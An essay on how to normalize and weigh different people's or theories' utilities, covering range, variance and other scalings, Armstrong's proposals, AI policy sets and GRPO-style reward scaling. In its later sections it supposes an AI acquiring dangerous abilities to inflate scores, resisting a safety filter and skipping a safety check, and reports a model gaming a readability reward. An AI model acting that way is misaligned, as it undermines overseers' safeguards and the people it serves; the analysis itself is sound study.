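Amartya Sen doubted that zero-one normalization was especially fair. He pointed out in 1970 that one could just as well give each person's worst option 0 and make that person's utilities add up to 1. This means dividing by the sum of the amounts by which the options exceed the worst one. That sum equals the number of options times the gap between the mean and the worst, so *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* treats Sen's proposal as scaling by that gap. Sepielli gave scaling by the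 gap between the best option and the mean as an example of an alternative.

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. To give everyone the same variance, one divides each person's utilities by its square root, the standard deviation:

$$\sigma_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\left(u_i(x) - \bar u_i\right)^2}$$

Here *n* is the number of options and *ū*<sub>i</sub> is the person's mean utility. A person's weight is 1/σ<sub>i</sub> instead of one divided by the range. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord also consider the average difference in utility between two options and the average distance from the median.

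If the normalizing set is the menu, none of these methods can satisfy menu independence. They all reduce to majority voting when only two options are left, and the pairwise votes on the office sites form a cycle. So whichever of the three sites a method picks, that site would lose to one of the others if the third were removed. Gustafsson also argues against variance normalization with his objection about plans that are worse according to every theory.

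### The office sites again

With the original three sites, variance scaling picks *y*, as zero-one normalization did. The standard deviations are almost equal, so Ann, Ben and Cal have nearly the same weight.

Adding *z*, the site with the three-hour commute for Cal, makes his utilities 4, 10, 0 and −30, with a mean of −4. The squared distances from the mean are 64, 196, 16 and 676, which average 238, so his standard deviation rises from 4.1 to 15.4. Ann's and Ben's standard deviations fall to 3.6, because *z* is close to the mean for both. Their utilities therefore get more weight and Cal's get less, so *w* wins.

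Next, take *z* off the list and suppose that the building at *y* has three identical floors. Somebody lists each floor as a separate option, which adds two exact duplicates of *y*. Ben's utilities are now 0, 6, 6, 6 and 10, with a mean of 5.6. The squared distances add up to 31.36 + 3 × 0.16 + 19.36 = 51.2. Dividing by 5 gives a variance of 10.24 and a standard deviation of 3.2. Ann's is 4 and Cal's is 4.12. The lead of *w* over *y* is therefore

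$$\frac{5}{4} + \frac{4}{3.2} - \frac{10}{4.12} \approx 1.25 + 1.25 - 2.43 = 0.07$$

so *w* wins. The table gives the totals of utility divided by standard deviation. It leaves out the means, which would shift all the totals in a row equally.

| Sites listed | Standard deviations (Ann, Ben, Cal) | *x* | *y* | *w* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x*, *y*, *w* | 4.08, 4.11, 4.11 | 3.42 | 3.89 | 3.66 |
| The same plus *z* | 3.56, 3.56, 15.43 | 3.07 | 2.33 | 4.21 |
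| The same plus two copies of *y* | 4.00, 3.20, 4.12 | 3.47 | 4.30 | 4.38 |

The duplicates hurt *y* because Ben's utility for it is near his mean. Each copy therefore shrinks his standard deviation, which gives more weight to his preference for *w*. A single copy would leave *y* ahead by 0.03. Under zero-one normalization, *y* still beats *w* by 1.6 to 1.5, because the copies don't change anyone's range.

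The other methods also switch to *w* when *z* is added, but they respond to duplicates in different ways.

| Scale | Winner from *x*, *y*, *w* | With *z* | With two copies of *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range (zero-one) | *y* | *w* | *y* |
| Best minus mean | *y* | *w* | *y* |
| Mean minus worst, or Sen's sum | *y* | *w* | *x* |
| Variance | *y* | *w* | *w* |
| Average difference between options | *y* | *w* | *w* |
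| Average distance from the median | *y* | *w* | *w* |

Under Sen's method, copying an option reduces the weight of the people who like it, because it increases the sum of their utilities. Scaling by the gap between best and mean has the opposite effect, because copies of a person's favourite bring the mean closer to the best, which shrinks the gap and gives that person more weight. Under this scaling, copying *y* only strengthens *y*, but a single copy of *w* makes *w* win. Someone may therefore be able to manipulate these methods by listing an existing site twice, without having to find a terrible one.

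### How much each option counts

The range depends only on which options are in the set. A mean or a variance also depends on how much weight each option gets, so computing either one requires a measure, which assigns every option a share of the total weight. The calculations above gave each listed option an equal share.

A different measure can make duplicates harmless. If the three floors split the one-third share that *y* had on its own, the standard deviations return to their original values and *y* wins. But somebody has to decide that the floors are one option, and it's less clear what to do if the top floor has a slightly better view. Somebody could also manipulate the result by changing the measure instead of the list. Giving *y* a share of 60% and the other two sites 20% each has the same effect as listing *y* three times.

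Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord take the shares from the same fundamental prior that they use for the expected range. Since they normalize across all decisions, adding *z* to one menu wouldn't change the weights, but the same is true of zero-one normalization with the expected range.

One clear advantage of the measure is that it lets variance normalization handle many unbounded theories, as MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord note in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020). Suppose Ana values every further year of life equally, and each possible length of life gets a share of the measure 1% smaller than the length one year shorter. Her range is infinite, but her standard deviation is only about 100 years, so her preferences still get a positive weight. This works only if the shares shrink fast enough. If a life of *N* years gets a share proportional to 1/*N*<sup>3</sup>, her variance is infinite too.

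### The case for variance

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord judge each method by a "principle of equal say", under which equally credible theories should have equal influence. They first reject scaling theories by the gap between the best option and the mean, or between the mean and the worst option. Suppose one theory rates 99 options at 0 and one at −1, and another rates 99 at 0 and one at 1. The theories are mirror images, so they should have equal weight. But the gap between best and mean is 0.01 for the first theory and 0.99 for the second, so equalizing that gap gives the first theory 99 times the weight. Equalizing the gap between mean and worst favors the second theory by the same factor. Scaling by range or variance gives the two theories equal weight.

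They reject the range because of cases like Sophie's. Suppose two theories each assign 100 options values from 0 to 1. The first puts 50 options at each end, and the second puts 98 at the midpoint and one at each end. Range normalization gives the theories equal weight. Their standard deviations are 0.5 and 0.07, so variance normalization gives the second about seven times as much weight as the first.

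This is attractive when most decisions concern middling options, since the second theory would otherwise rarely affect the outcome. But when the choice is between the second theory's best and worst options, that theory outweighs seven equally credible theories of the first kind, which is less attractive.

Two formal arguments support scaling by variance. The first represents each theory as a point in a space with one axis for each option. Ann's utilities for the three sites put her at (10, 0, 5). Someone indifferent among the sites would be on the line where all three coordinates are equal, and would have no influence, so Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord measure a theory's influence by its distance from that line. The point on the line nearest to Ann is (5, 5, 5), at a distance of √(25 + 25 + 0) ≈ 7.07.

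This distance is √*n* times the standard deviation, not equal to it as they say. The factor is the same for everyone, so equal distances still require equal variances.

The result depends on how one measures distance.

| Measure of distance | Ann's distance from the line | What everyone then has in common |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 7.07 | Variance |
| Sum of the gaps along the axes | 10 | Average distance from the median |
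| Largest gap along any axis | 5 | Range |

If distance is measured by the largest gap alone, the nearest point on the line is halfway between a person's best and worst utilities, and the distance is half the range. A defender of zero-one normalization can therefore accept the whole argument and choose this measure. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord prefer straight-line distance because it treats all directions alike, but they admit it isn't obviously correct here. The argument does rule out both methods based on a gap from the mean.

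Their second argument uses the idea of voting power. Suppose we know nothing about how the rest of a group will decide, and we give Ann a very small say. She can reverse the order of two options only if the others are almost evenly split between them. The larger the difference in utility between the options for her, the more near-ties she can reverse, so her chance of changing the order is proportional to that difference. Giving everyone the same chance therefore means equalizing the average difference between options across people.

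But Ann also gains more from changing the result when the difference is larger. Her expected gain from a pair of options is her chance of reversing their order multiplied by the difference, so it is proportional to the difference squared. Averaged over all pairs, the squared difference is twice the variance. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord consider expected gain the more natural measure of influence, because under utilitarianism it matters much less to change a decision about a pinprick than one about a million deaths.

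This second argument supports variance but not the range. However, its proof assumes that relabeling the options wouldn't change any of the probabilities, and that the rest of the group is never exactly indifferent between two options. Three identical floors violate the second assumption, so the argument doesn't support using variance on a list with known duplicates.

### Duplicates and irrelevant news

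Stuart Armstrong, who worked on these methods with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, took a less favourable view of variance. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, he writes that they found no method clearly superior in every way, and that the zero-one rule, which he calls the "dumbest", has surprisingly good properties.

One of these properties is cloning indifference: adding exact duplicates of options doesn't affect the weights. Of the five methods he compares, only zero-one normalization has it. Another is that reversing all of a theory's preferences leaves its weight unchanged. The two methods based on a gap from the mean lack this property.

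He also asks what happens when plans can depend on news that nobody cares about. Suppose a firm will choose between two offices if a sale goes through and between two party venues if it doesn't, and each outcome is equally likely. Ann cares only about the office and Ben only about the venue, and each values their favourite at 4 more than the alternative. The options are complete plans, such as "the first office if the sale succeeds, the second venue if it fails". Each person has an expected utility of 2 under half of the plans and 0 under the other half, so both have a standard deviation of 1.

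Now suppose the letter confirming the sale is equally likely to be in blue or black ink, and the plan may name a different office for each colour. The four possible plans give Ann expected utilities of 2, 1, 1 and 0. Her standard deviation falls to 0.71, and her weight rises by 41% relative to Ben's. If Ben also cared which office was chosen, letting plans depend on the ink could change the firm's choice. The ranges stay the same, because Ann's best plan names her favourite office for both colours and her worst plan names it for neither.

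Armstrong distinguishes weak from strong irrelevance. In this simple setting, weak irrelevance requires the relative weights to stay the same when the ink is the only news. Scaling by variance meets this requirement, because the extra plans shrink everybody's standard deviation by the same factor. It fails strong irrelevance, which also covers cases with other news that does matter, such as whether the sale succeeds. Scaling by the average difference fails even weak irrelevance, because the average difference shrinks by a factor that depends on how a person's utilities are spread out.

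| Scale | Unaffected by reversal | Cloning indifference | Weak irrelevance | Strong irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Best minus mean | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mean minus worst | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Variance | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Average difference | Yes | No | No | No |

Armstrong considers the failure over irrelevant news a serious worry. Almost any decision comes with irrelevant details, such as the colour of ink, and nobody could list them all. As with duplicates, a carefully chosen measure could fix particular cases, but whoever chose it would first have to know which details were irrelevant.

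### Using everyone's favourites as the baseline

Despite these results, Armstrong found scaling by the gap between best and mean most appealing. He interprets the mean as the result of acting at random, so the gap is what a theory gains when its best option is chosen instead. But acting at random is hard to define. In *Best utility normalisation method to date?*, he asks how to count an option that leads to twenty further choices when the alternative leads to none. He also objects that a random choice may include options nobody would consider sensible.

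He therefore replaces the mean with a "random dictator", which picks one theory at random and chooses the option that ranks highest under it. In the office example, this gives *x*, *y* and *w* a one-third chance each, because each site is somebody's favourite. The baseline is the same as the mean of the original three sites, and *y* beats *w* by 3.16 to 3.14. Adding *z* changes nothing because it isn't anyone's favourite, and neither does adding copies of *y*, although both changes caused problems for variance.

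Under this scaling, adding an option can still change the result if it becomes someone's new favourite. Suppose the firm adds *v*, the site across the road from Cal's house, worth 20 to him and 0 to the others. The baseline now gives a one-third chance to *v* instead of *y*, and *w* wins with 2.5 to *y*'s 1.73.

A person's weight also depends on what the others want. If the firm has to choose between *w* and *y*, Ann and Ben both want *w*, so the random dictator picks it two times out of three. That puts Ann and Ben closer on average to their best result than Cal, so their divisors are smaller. After scaling, the difference between the two sites is 3 for each of them and 1.5 for Cal. Together they outweigh Cal four to one, though they outnumber Cal only two to one. Armstrong acknowledges this double counting and hasn't found a fix without problems of its own.

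He also claims, without proof, that any normalization that is independent of irrelevant alternatives must either be dictatorial or sometimes choose an option that is worse for everyone. The majority cycle among the office sites illustrates the difficulty for weights calculated from the menu. The claim is too broad if it refers only to menu independence, which a fixed reference set satisfies.

A commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison* suggests such a fixed standard, in which one dollar is worth the same under every theory. This amounts to a reference set with two outcomes, the present situation and the same situation with a dollar more. Adding sites or duplicates to the menu then does not change the weights, but a theory that places almost no value on money gets an enormous weight. The commenter proposes reducing this risk by replacing the dollar with a small share of everything one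 owns.

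## How an AI's possible actions would set people's weights

The commenter suggested the dollar standard because zero-one normalization would make an agent's behaviour depend on remote possibilities it will never act on. The commenter was objecting to normalizing over the set of the agent's policies, as Armstrong does in *Intertheoretic utility comparison*. A policy is a plan that gives an action for every situation the agent might observe. Armstrong considers this set natural because policies are what the agent really controls.

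He had in mind one agent that is unsure which of several utility functions to follow, but the functions could also belong to different people an AI system serves. The endpoints are then each person's expected utility if the system makes the worst or best possible decisions for them. *Normalising utility as willingness to pay* interprets the range between them as the most utility you would give up to control the system's decisions yourself instead of leaving them to a nemesis who wants to minimize your utility. The range therefore measures how much power the system has over a person, and the person's weight is one divided by the range.

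Armstrong replied to the commenter that the method is less strange than it sounds, because it takes the range from the expected utilities of policies rather than from the best and worst things that could ever happen. Ana's range in the raffle example similarly came from the expected utilities of acts.

Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, rescale several people's rewards in the same way. They point out that an AI that learns what people want by watching them act can't learn the unit of their rewards. They prefer rules that use only each person's ranking of the policies over rules that add up the rescaled rewards. One such rule scores a policy by the share of all possible policies that each person ranks below it. These rules need no common unit, but they still depend on the option set, because adding policies changes those shares.

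### What "can" means

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal's firm lets an AI system run the office calendar. Moving the weekly meeting from the afternoon to the morning would be worth 4 to Ben and −3 to Ann, and Cal doesn't mind either way. Ann's and Ben's utilities each have a range of 10 over everything the system can do with the calendar. After normalization, the move adds 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 to the total, so the system makes it.

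The firm then lets the system order lunch too. Ordinary lunches, good and bad, widen both Ann's and Ben's ranges to 12. But Ben is allergic to peanuts, and the system could now serve him some without warning, which would leave him 88 worse off than the worst ordinary lunch would. His range is 12 or 100, depending on whether serving him peanuts counts as something the system "can" do.

The AI can order the peanuts in the physical sense, because nothing stops it from placing the order. This sense is so broad that a system that doesn't know a safe's combination can still enter the right one. Using expected utilities limits the effect of such cases, since any particular four-digit code has only a one-in-10,000 chance of opening the safe.

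"Can" may also mean "is permitted to". If the firm has told the system never to order peanuts, Ben's range is 12, even if the system is able to disobey.

Or the set might include only what the system is at all likely to do. Ben's range then stays at 12 without any instruction if the system has no tendency to poison people. But this definition needs a cutoff for what counts as likely. Without one, a system that always follows the same policy has only one option, and everybody's range is 0. The definition is also circular, because what the system is likely to do depends on people's weights.

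### Power over people and their weight

Armstrong's phrase "the choices that it can make" fits the physical sense best. In that sense, Ben loses his morning meeting if the system is given access to lunch.

| What the system can do | Ann's range | Ben's range | Morning total minus afternoon total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the calendar | 10 | 10 | 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 |
| Run the calendar and order any lunch | 12 | 100 | 0.04 − 0.25 = −0.21 |
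| The same, with a filter that blocks peanuts | 12 | 12 | 0.33 − 0.25 = 0.08 |

The system never orders peanuts in these cases, and nobody changes their mind about the meeting. Ben's preferences get less weight on an ordinary question merely because he is the person the system could harm most, and a safeguard restores that weight.

One could reply, as with Ben's small say over snacks, that he needs most of his claim to stay alive. But before the system could order lunch, he was safe from it and had an equal say about meetings. The firm created the danger, and Ben's preferences count for less because of it.

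A real filter may not work every time. If the system could get peanuts past it with probability *p*, Ben's range would be 12 + 88*p*. The meeting moves to the morning only if this is below 16, so *p* has to be below about 4.5%. Ben's influence on the meeting time therefore depends on how secure the filter is.

Beneficial capabilities have the same effect. Suppose the system learns to design a treatment for an illness Ann has. Her best possible outcome improves, so her range grows and her views about meetings and lunches count for less, even if the firm decides the treatment is too expensive.

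### Before and after a capability gain

Suppose the system recalculates the weights whenever its abilities change, and that each later change to the meeting time lowers Ann's and Ben's utilities by 0.2. In January the system can run only the calendar, and it moves the meeting to the morning. In February it gains access to lunch orders. Moving the meeting back to the afternoon now gives Ann a weighted gain of 2.8/12 = 0.23 and Ben a weighted loss of 4.2/100 = 0.04, so the system moves it back. In March the firm installs a perfect filter. Moving the meeting to the morning now gives Ben a weighted gain of 3.8/12 = 0.32 and Ann a weighted loss of 3.2/12 = 0.27, so the system moves it again. Ann and Ben end up with the January schedule, but each loses 0.4 from the two later changes.

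The system's weights could have stayed the same all year if it had foreseen the changes in its options. Policies cover later decisions as well as present ones, so a set of policies drawn up in January could include February's lunches. But the firm would have to know in January what the system will be able to do in March, and developers often find out what a system can do only by testing it.

### Limited and unlimited wants

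People's weights matter less than these examples suggest when people want different amounts of the same thing. Suppose an AI can divide 1,000,000 units of resources between Ana and Ben. Ben's utility rises steadily up to 10 units and then stays flat, while Ana values every unit equally. Each would get nothing under the policy that is worst for them, so Ben's range covers 10 units and Ana's covers 1,000,000.

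One unit therefore adds 0.1 to Ben's normalized utility, as long as he has fewer than 10, and one millionth to Ana's. Until he has 10, his preference for a unit gets 100,000 times as much weight as hers, but he needs only those 10.

| Division | Ben's score | Ana's score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything to Ana | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Half each | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 10 units to Ben, the rest to Ana | 1 | 0.99999 | 1.99999 |

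The best policy gives both of them almost everything they want. Ana loses only 10 units in a million because of her tiny weight per unit. Weights determine who gets a unit that two people both want, and Ana and Ben hardly compete. Ben would get his 10 units even if the AI controlled only 11 in total. Each unit would then count 0.1 for him and 0.09 for Ana, and that slight advantage would get him the same 10 units as his enormous advantage does when there are a million.

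The division depends on how many people have limited wants. If there are 99,999 people like Ben, the AI gives them 999,990 units and leaves Ana with 10. If there are only two people, both like Ana, every way of sharing out the resources scores the same under the rule, as every wage did when both sides valued every increase equally.

Satisfying a limited want can also take most of the resources. Suppose the units are land, and Ben, who likes empty landscapes, wants only that 900,000 of them be left untouched. Doing so and giving Ana the rest scores 1 for Ben and 0.1 for Ana. The total of 1.1 beats the 1 point from giving her everything, so she loses nine tenths of the resources even if Ben's wish is quite mild.

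The size of the weights matters again when there is risk. Suppose the AI uses 1,000 units on a safety check that prevents a 1% chance of Ben losing his 10 units. Skipping the check would add 0.001 to Ana's expected score and subtract 0.01 from Ben's, so the AI runs the check. If a unit counted almost as much for Ana as for Ben, the AI would skip the check.

A comment on *Best utility normalisation method to date?* raises a related problem that arises when the amount to divide is unknown. The comment is about total utilitarianism in a universe of unknown size, but Ana's preferences have the same structure. Suppose the AI will probably control 100 units, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of 1,000,000. Ana's expected range is then about 1,100 units, and Ben's is 10 either way. If the AI keeps the weights based on these ranges and ends up controlling a million units, Ana has about 909 points at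 stake to Ben's 1, so she wins any all-or-nothing conflict. If it controls only 100, she loses because she has about 0.09 of a point at stake and Ben still has 1.

Armstrong suggested normalizing separately for each possible size, so that each person gets a full point in both cases. Ana's weight per unit is then smaller when there is more to divide. He recognized that this gives different results from normalizing once under uncertainty, and he had no obvious improvement. The AI therefore has to choose between weights that can become lopsided and weights that change when it learns something.

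### Who gains by changing what the AI can do

Anyone who can add an option can shift the weights, as the chair did with the office sites. With an AI, connecting the system to a new tool adds thousands of options, so nobody has to propose a bad one. If Ann wants afternoon meetings, she can recommend connecting the lunch service for its good salads. The system could then also serve peanuts to Ben, who is allergic, and adding that very bad option reduces the weight of his preference about meeting times. Ben could recover his weight by hiding his allergy, but then the system might serve him peanuts.

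A developer has more influence than a user because it decides which tools and safeguards every customer gets. If it tests its filters more thoroughly for the dangers that worry its own staff than for other dangers, its staff become safer and also keep more weight. The developer may not intend this. Every security update changes somebody's range, and it would be hard to tell whether the developer made an update for security or for its own advantage.

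The AI might also gain, depending on how its developer measures success. Suppose Ann's utilities run from 0 to 10 and the system gives her 5, for a score of 0.5. If it acquires the power to push her down to −90, the same outcome scores 95/100 = 0.95. A system trained to raise the total of everybody's current scores could therefore raise it by acquiring dangerous abilities and never using them. To prevent this, the developer must compare only totals calculated from the same option set.

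A system that judges the future by its present weights has no reason to inflate scores in this way, but it may have reason to resist safeguards. By its February weights, the morning meeting is worse than the afternoon one by 0.21, and the system can predict that it will choose the morning once the firm installs the filter. It doesn't expect to order peanuts anyway, so by those weights the filter brings a small loss and no benefit.

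Armstrong's random-dictator version would remove some of these incentives. Nobody's favourite policy includes poisoning Ben, so the ability to poison him would not affect anyone's weight. However, a commenter notes that if people can choose which policy to submit, they could name one that is slightly worse for themselves and ruinous for others. That would lower the others' weights, and two people might agree to do it together.

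### Fixing the set before deployment

The firm could instead fix the normalizing set before it starts using the system, for example as everything the system can do with the calendar in January. Ann's and Ben's ranges then stay at 10, whatever tools the system gets later. As with the firm's list of snacks, a score far below 0 protects Ben from peanuts, and he keeps his equal say about meetings. Neither Ann nor the system can change the weights by adding an ability, and the weights give the system no reason to resist a filter.

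This version is the most attractive for a system whose abilities are still growing. But because it uses a fixed reference set, whoever draws up the set can handpick the options, and the developer is best placed to do this. A calendar may also be a poor basis for weighing people in decisions about health or money, just as snacks were for decisions about music.

In the example with Ana and Ben, suppose the developer fixed the weights using the options the AI had when it controlled 11 units, and it now controls a million. Ben still gets his 10 units, but skipping the safety check now adds 1,000/11, or about 91 points, to Ana's score and subtracts only 0.01 from Ben's. The AI therefore skips the check, though it would keep it if the weights were based on its present abilities. To prevent this, the developer would need to include large-scale outcomes in the option set from the beginning or establish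 some protections that no total score can override.

### Scaling over sampled outputs

No developer can list every policy of a language model. A commenter on *Normalising utility as willingness to pay* suggests drawing a few random actions and giving the worst one a utility of 0. Developers who train models already do something similar, though they usually divide by the standard deviation rather than the range.

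A common training method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of outputs for the same prompt, and a reward function scores each one. GRPO subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's scores. The result, called the advantage, determines which outputs training makes more likely. The outputs are a sample of what the model is likely to do, so an ability that it almost never uses has practically no effect on the scale.

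The simplest way to combine several rewards is to add them before scaling. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, prove that the rewards with the highest variance then have the most influence. If two unrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their formula gives correlations with the advantage of about 0.2 and 0.98. Dividing each reward by its own standard deviation before adding makes both correlations about 0.71. It also makes the ranking of outputs independent of each reward's zero and unit, as zero-one normalization does for people's utilities.

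One experiment tested separate scaling on translation from English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. A small Llama model trained with plain GRPO improved its readability score from 0.67 to 0.90, while its accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, it avoided difficult Japanese words by not writing in Japanese at all. With separate scaling, readability was 0.69 and accuracy was 0.66. Another language model, acting as a judge, preferred these translations to the untrained model's in 68.8% of cases, compared with 35.6% for plain GRPO. The experiment shows that scaling can stop one objective from swamping another, but it doesn't show whether equal variance is fair to people, because its rewards don't represent people.

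In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) also scale each reward by its standard deviation within the group before adding the rewards, then rescale the sums across the whole training batch. Their rewards are objectives too, such as correctness, format and length. When they trained a small Qwen model to use software tools, with four outputs per question, accuracy averaged 32.8%, compared with 30.2% under plain GRPO. The share of outputs in the correct format was 80.7%, compared with 76.3%.

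The paper's simplest example has two outputs and two rewards that can each be 0 or 1. If only one reward distinguishes the outputs, their advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If both rewards favour the same output, the advantages are −1.41 and 1.41. Each reward that distinguishes the outputs therefore has the same fixed influence, as does each person with a preference when utilities are normalized over two options.

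Larger samples contain more information about strength, but a single bad output can change the result. Suppose a model writes three answers, and we score them for helpfulness and brevity.

| | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Brevity | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Advantage | 0.52 | 0.19 | −0.71 |
| Advantage if the third answer's helpfulness is −10 | 0.10 | 2.02 | −2.12 |

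With the original sample, training favours the first answer. If the third answer is instead terribly unhelpful, the standard deviation for helpfulness rises from 0.41 to 4.97, and training favours the short second answer. The unhelpful answer has the same effect as the site with the three-hour commute, except that it gets into the set by chance.

A reward on which all outputs score nearly the same causes the opposite problem, because dividing by a tiny standard deviation magnifies meaningless differences. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026), which adopts the method from *GDPO*, adds a small constant to each standard deviation before dividing. Under zero-one normalization, a person's influence jumps from none to full once they have even a barely perceptible preference, and the constant avoids this jump. However, it also makes a reward's unit matter again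 when differences in that reward are small compared with the constant.

Liu and colleagues also found that weights don't reliably control outcomes. In an experiment on mathematics problems, they cut the weight of a reward for short answers to three quarters and then to half. On a set of competition problems, the share of overlong answers changed by no more than 1.3 percentage points. Shortness was so much easier for the model to learn than correctness that, like Ben's 10 units, it didn't need much weight.

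### When the signals come from people

Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, scale rewards separately for different groups of users. They too use the standard deviation, but they calculate it from all the rewards recorded so far in training for a group of users, not just the rewards for the outputs to one prompt. A user group's scale therefore doesn't depend on one unlucky sample.

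They trained a model to predict which film a user would watch next. The gap is the difference in accuracy between the best-served and worst-served groups of users.

| Scaling | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Within the outputs to one prompt (plain GRPO) | 71.9% | 12.5 points |
| Within each user group, current batch only | 73.7% | 11.2 points |
| Within each user group, whole training history | 75.7% | 11.3 points |

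Only the last method's improvement in accuracy over plain GRPO was statistically significant. Assigning users to groups at random removed the benefit. The method assumes that the groups stay the same over time. A history of the model's own outputs changes as the model learns, so it is not a fixed reference set.

The experiment concerns personalization, where each output is for one user, so the system never has to weigh Ann's score for an output against Ben's. Other researchers combine different people's scores for the same output. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), each group of people has a model that predicts the group's preferences and scores every sampled output. *APPA* (2026) uses a similar setup and adjusts the groups' weights during training to balance average results against those of the worst-off group.

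The predictions in both papers are probabilities, so they lie between 0 and 1, but that doesn't make them zero-one normalized. One group's scores might run from 0.1 to 0.9 and another's from 0.45 to 0.55, giving the first group eight times the range. Stretching both to the full scale would equalize the ranges, but it might exaggerate differences that barely matter to the second group. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), which learns a separate reward for each party, acknowledges that weighting the parties equally is partly a normative choice.

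### Duplicate responses

Option sets also affect training at an earlier stage, when developers learn a reward function from people's choices between pairs of responses. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang show in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) that adding near-duplicates of a response can change what a standard method learns. The method ranks responses in the same order as their average win rates, which depend on how many copies of each opponent are in the data.

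Suppose people compare three descriptions of Paris, one emphasizing romance, one art and one food. Romance wins 45% of comparisons with art and 75% of those with food, for an average of 60%. Art wins 55% against romance and 60% against food, for an average of 57.5%. Now add two copies of the romantic description, each of which ties with the original. Romance's average falls to 55% and art's to 56.25%, so art now ranks first, although nobody's preferences have changed.

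Procaccia and colleagues obtained a similar reversal using a language model to write descriptions of Paris and simulate annotators with different tastes. Romance had the highest average reward in the original data, but art did after they added near-duplicates. They present this as an illustration, not as evidence of how often such reversals happen in practice.

The paper's remedy weights each response by the share of all possible responses that are closer to it than to any other response in the data. Near-duplicates therefore split one share, and the rewards for the three topics stayed roughly the same. This corrects for duplicated responses but does not put different people on a common scale. The paper also proves that with two annotators whose tastes may differ, even unlimited comparisons can't always reveal the average of their rewards.

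The remedy again requires somebody to define the set of all possible responses. Procaccia and colleagues represent each response as a point in a high-dimensional space and use a cube in that space as the full set. They got similar results with other sets, but a response's weight still depends on how much empty space around it the researchers decide to include.
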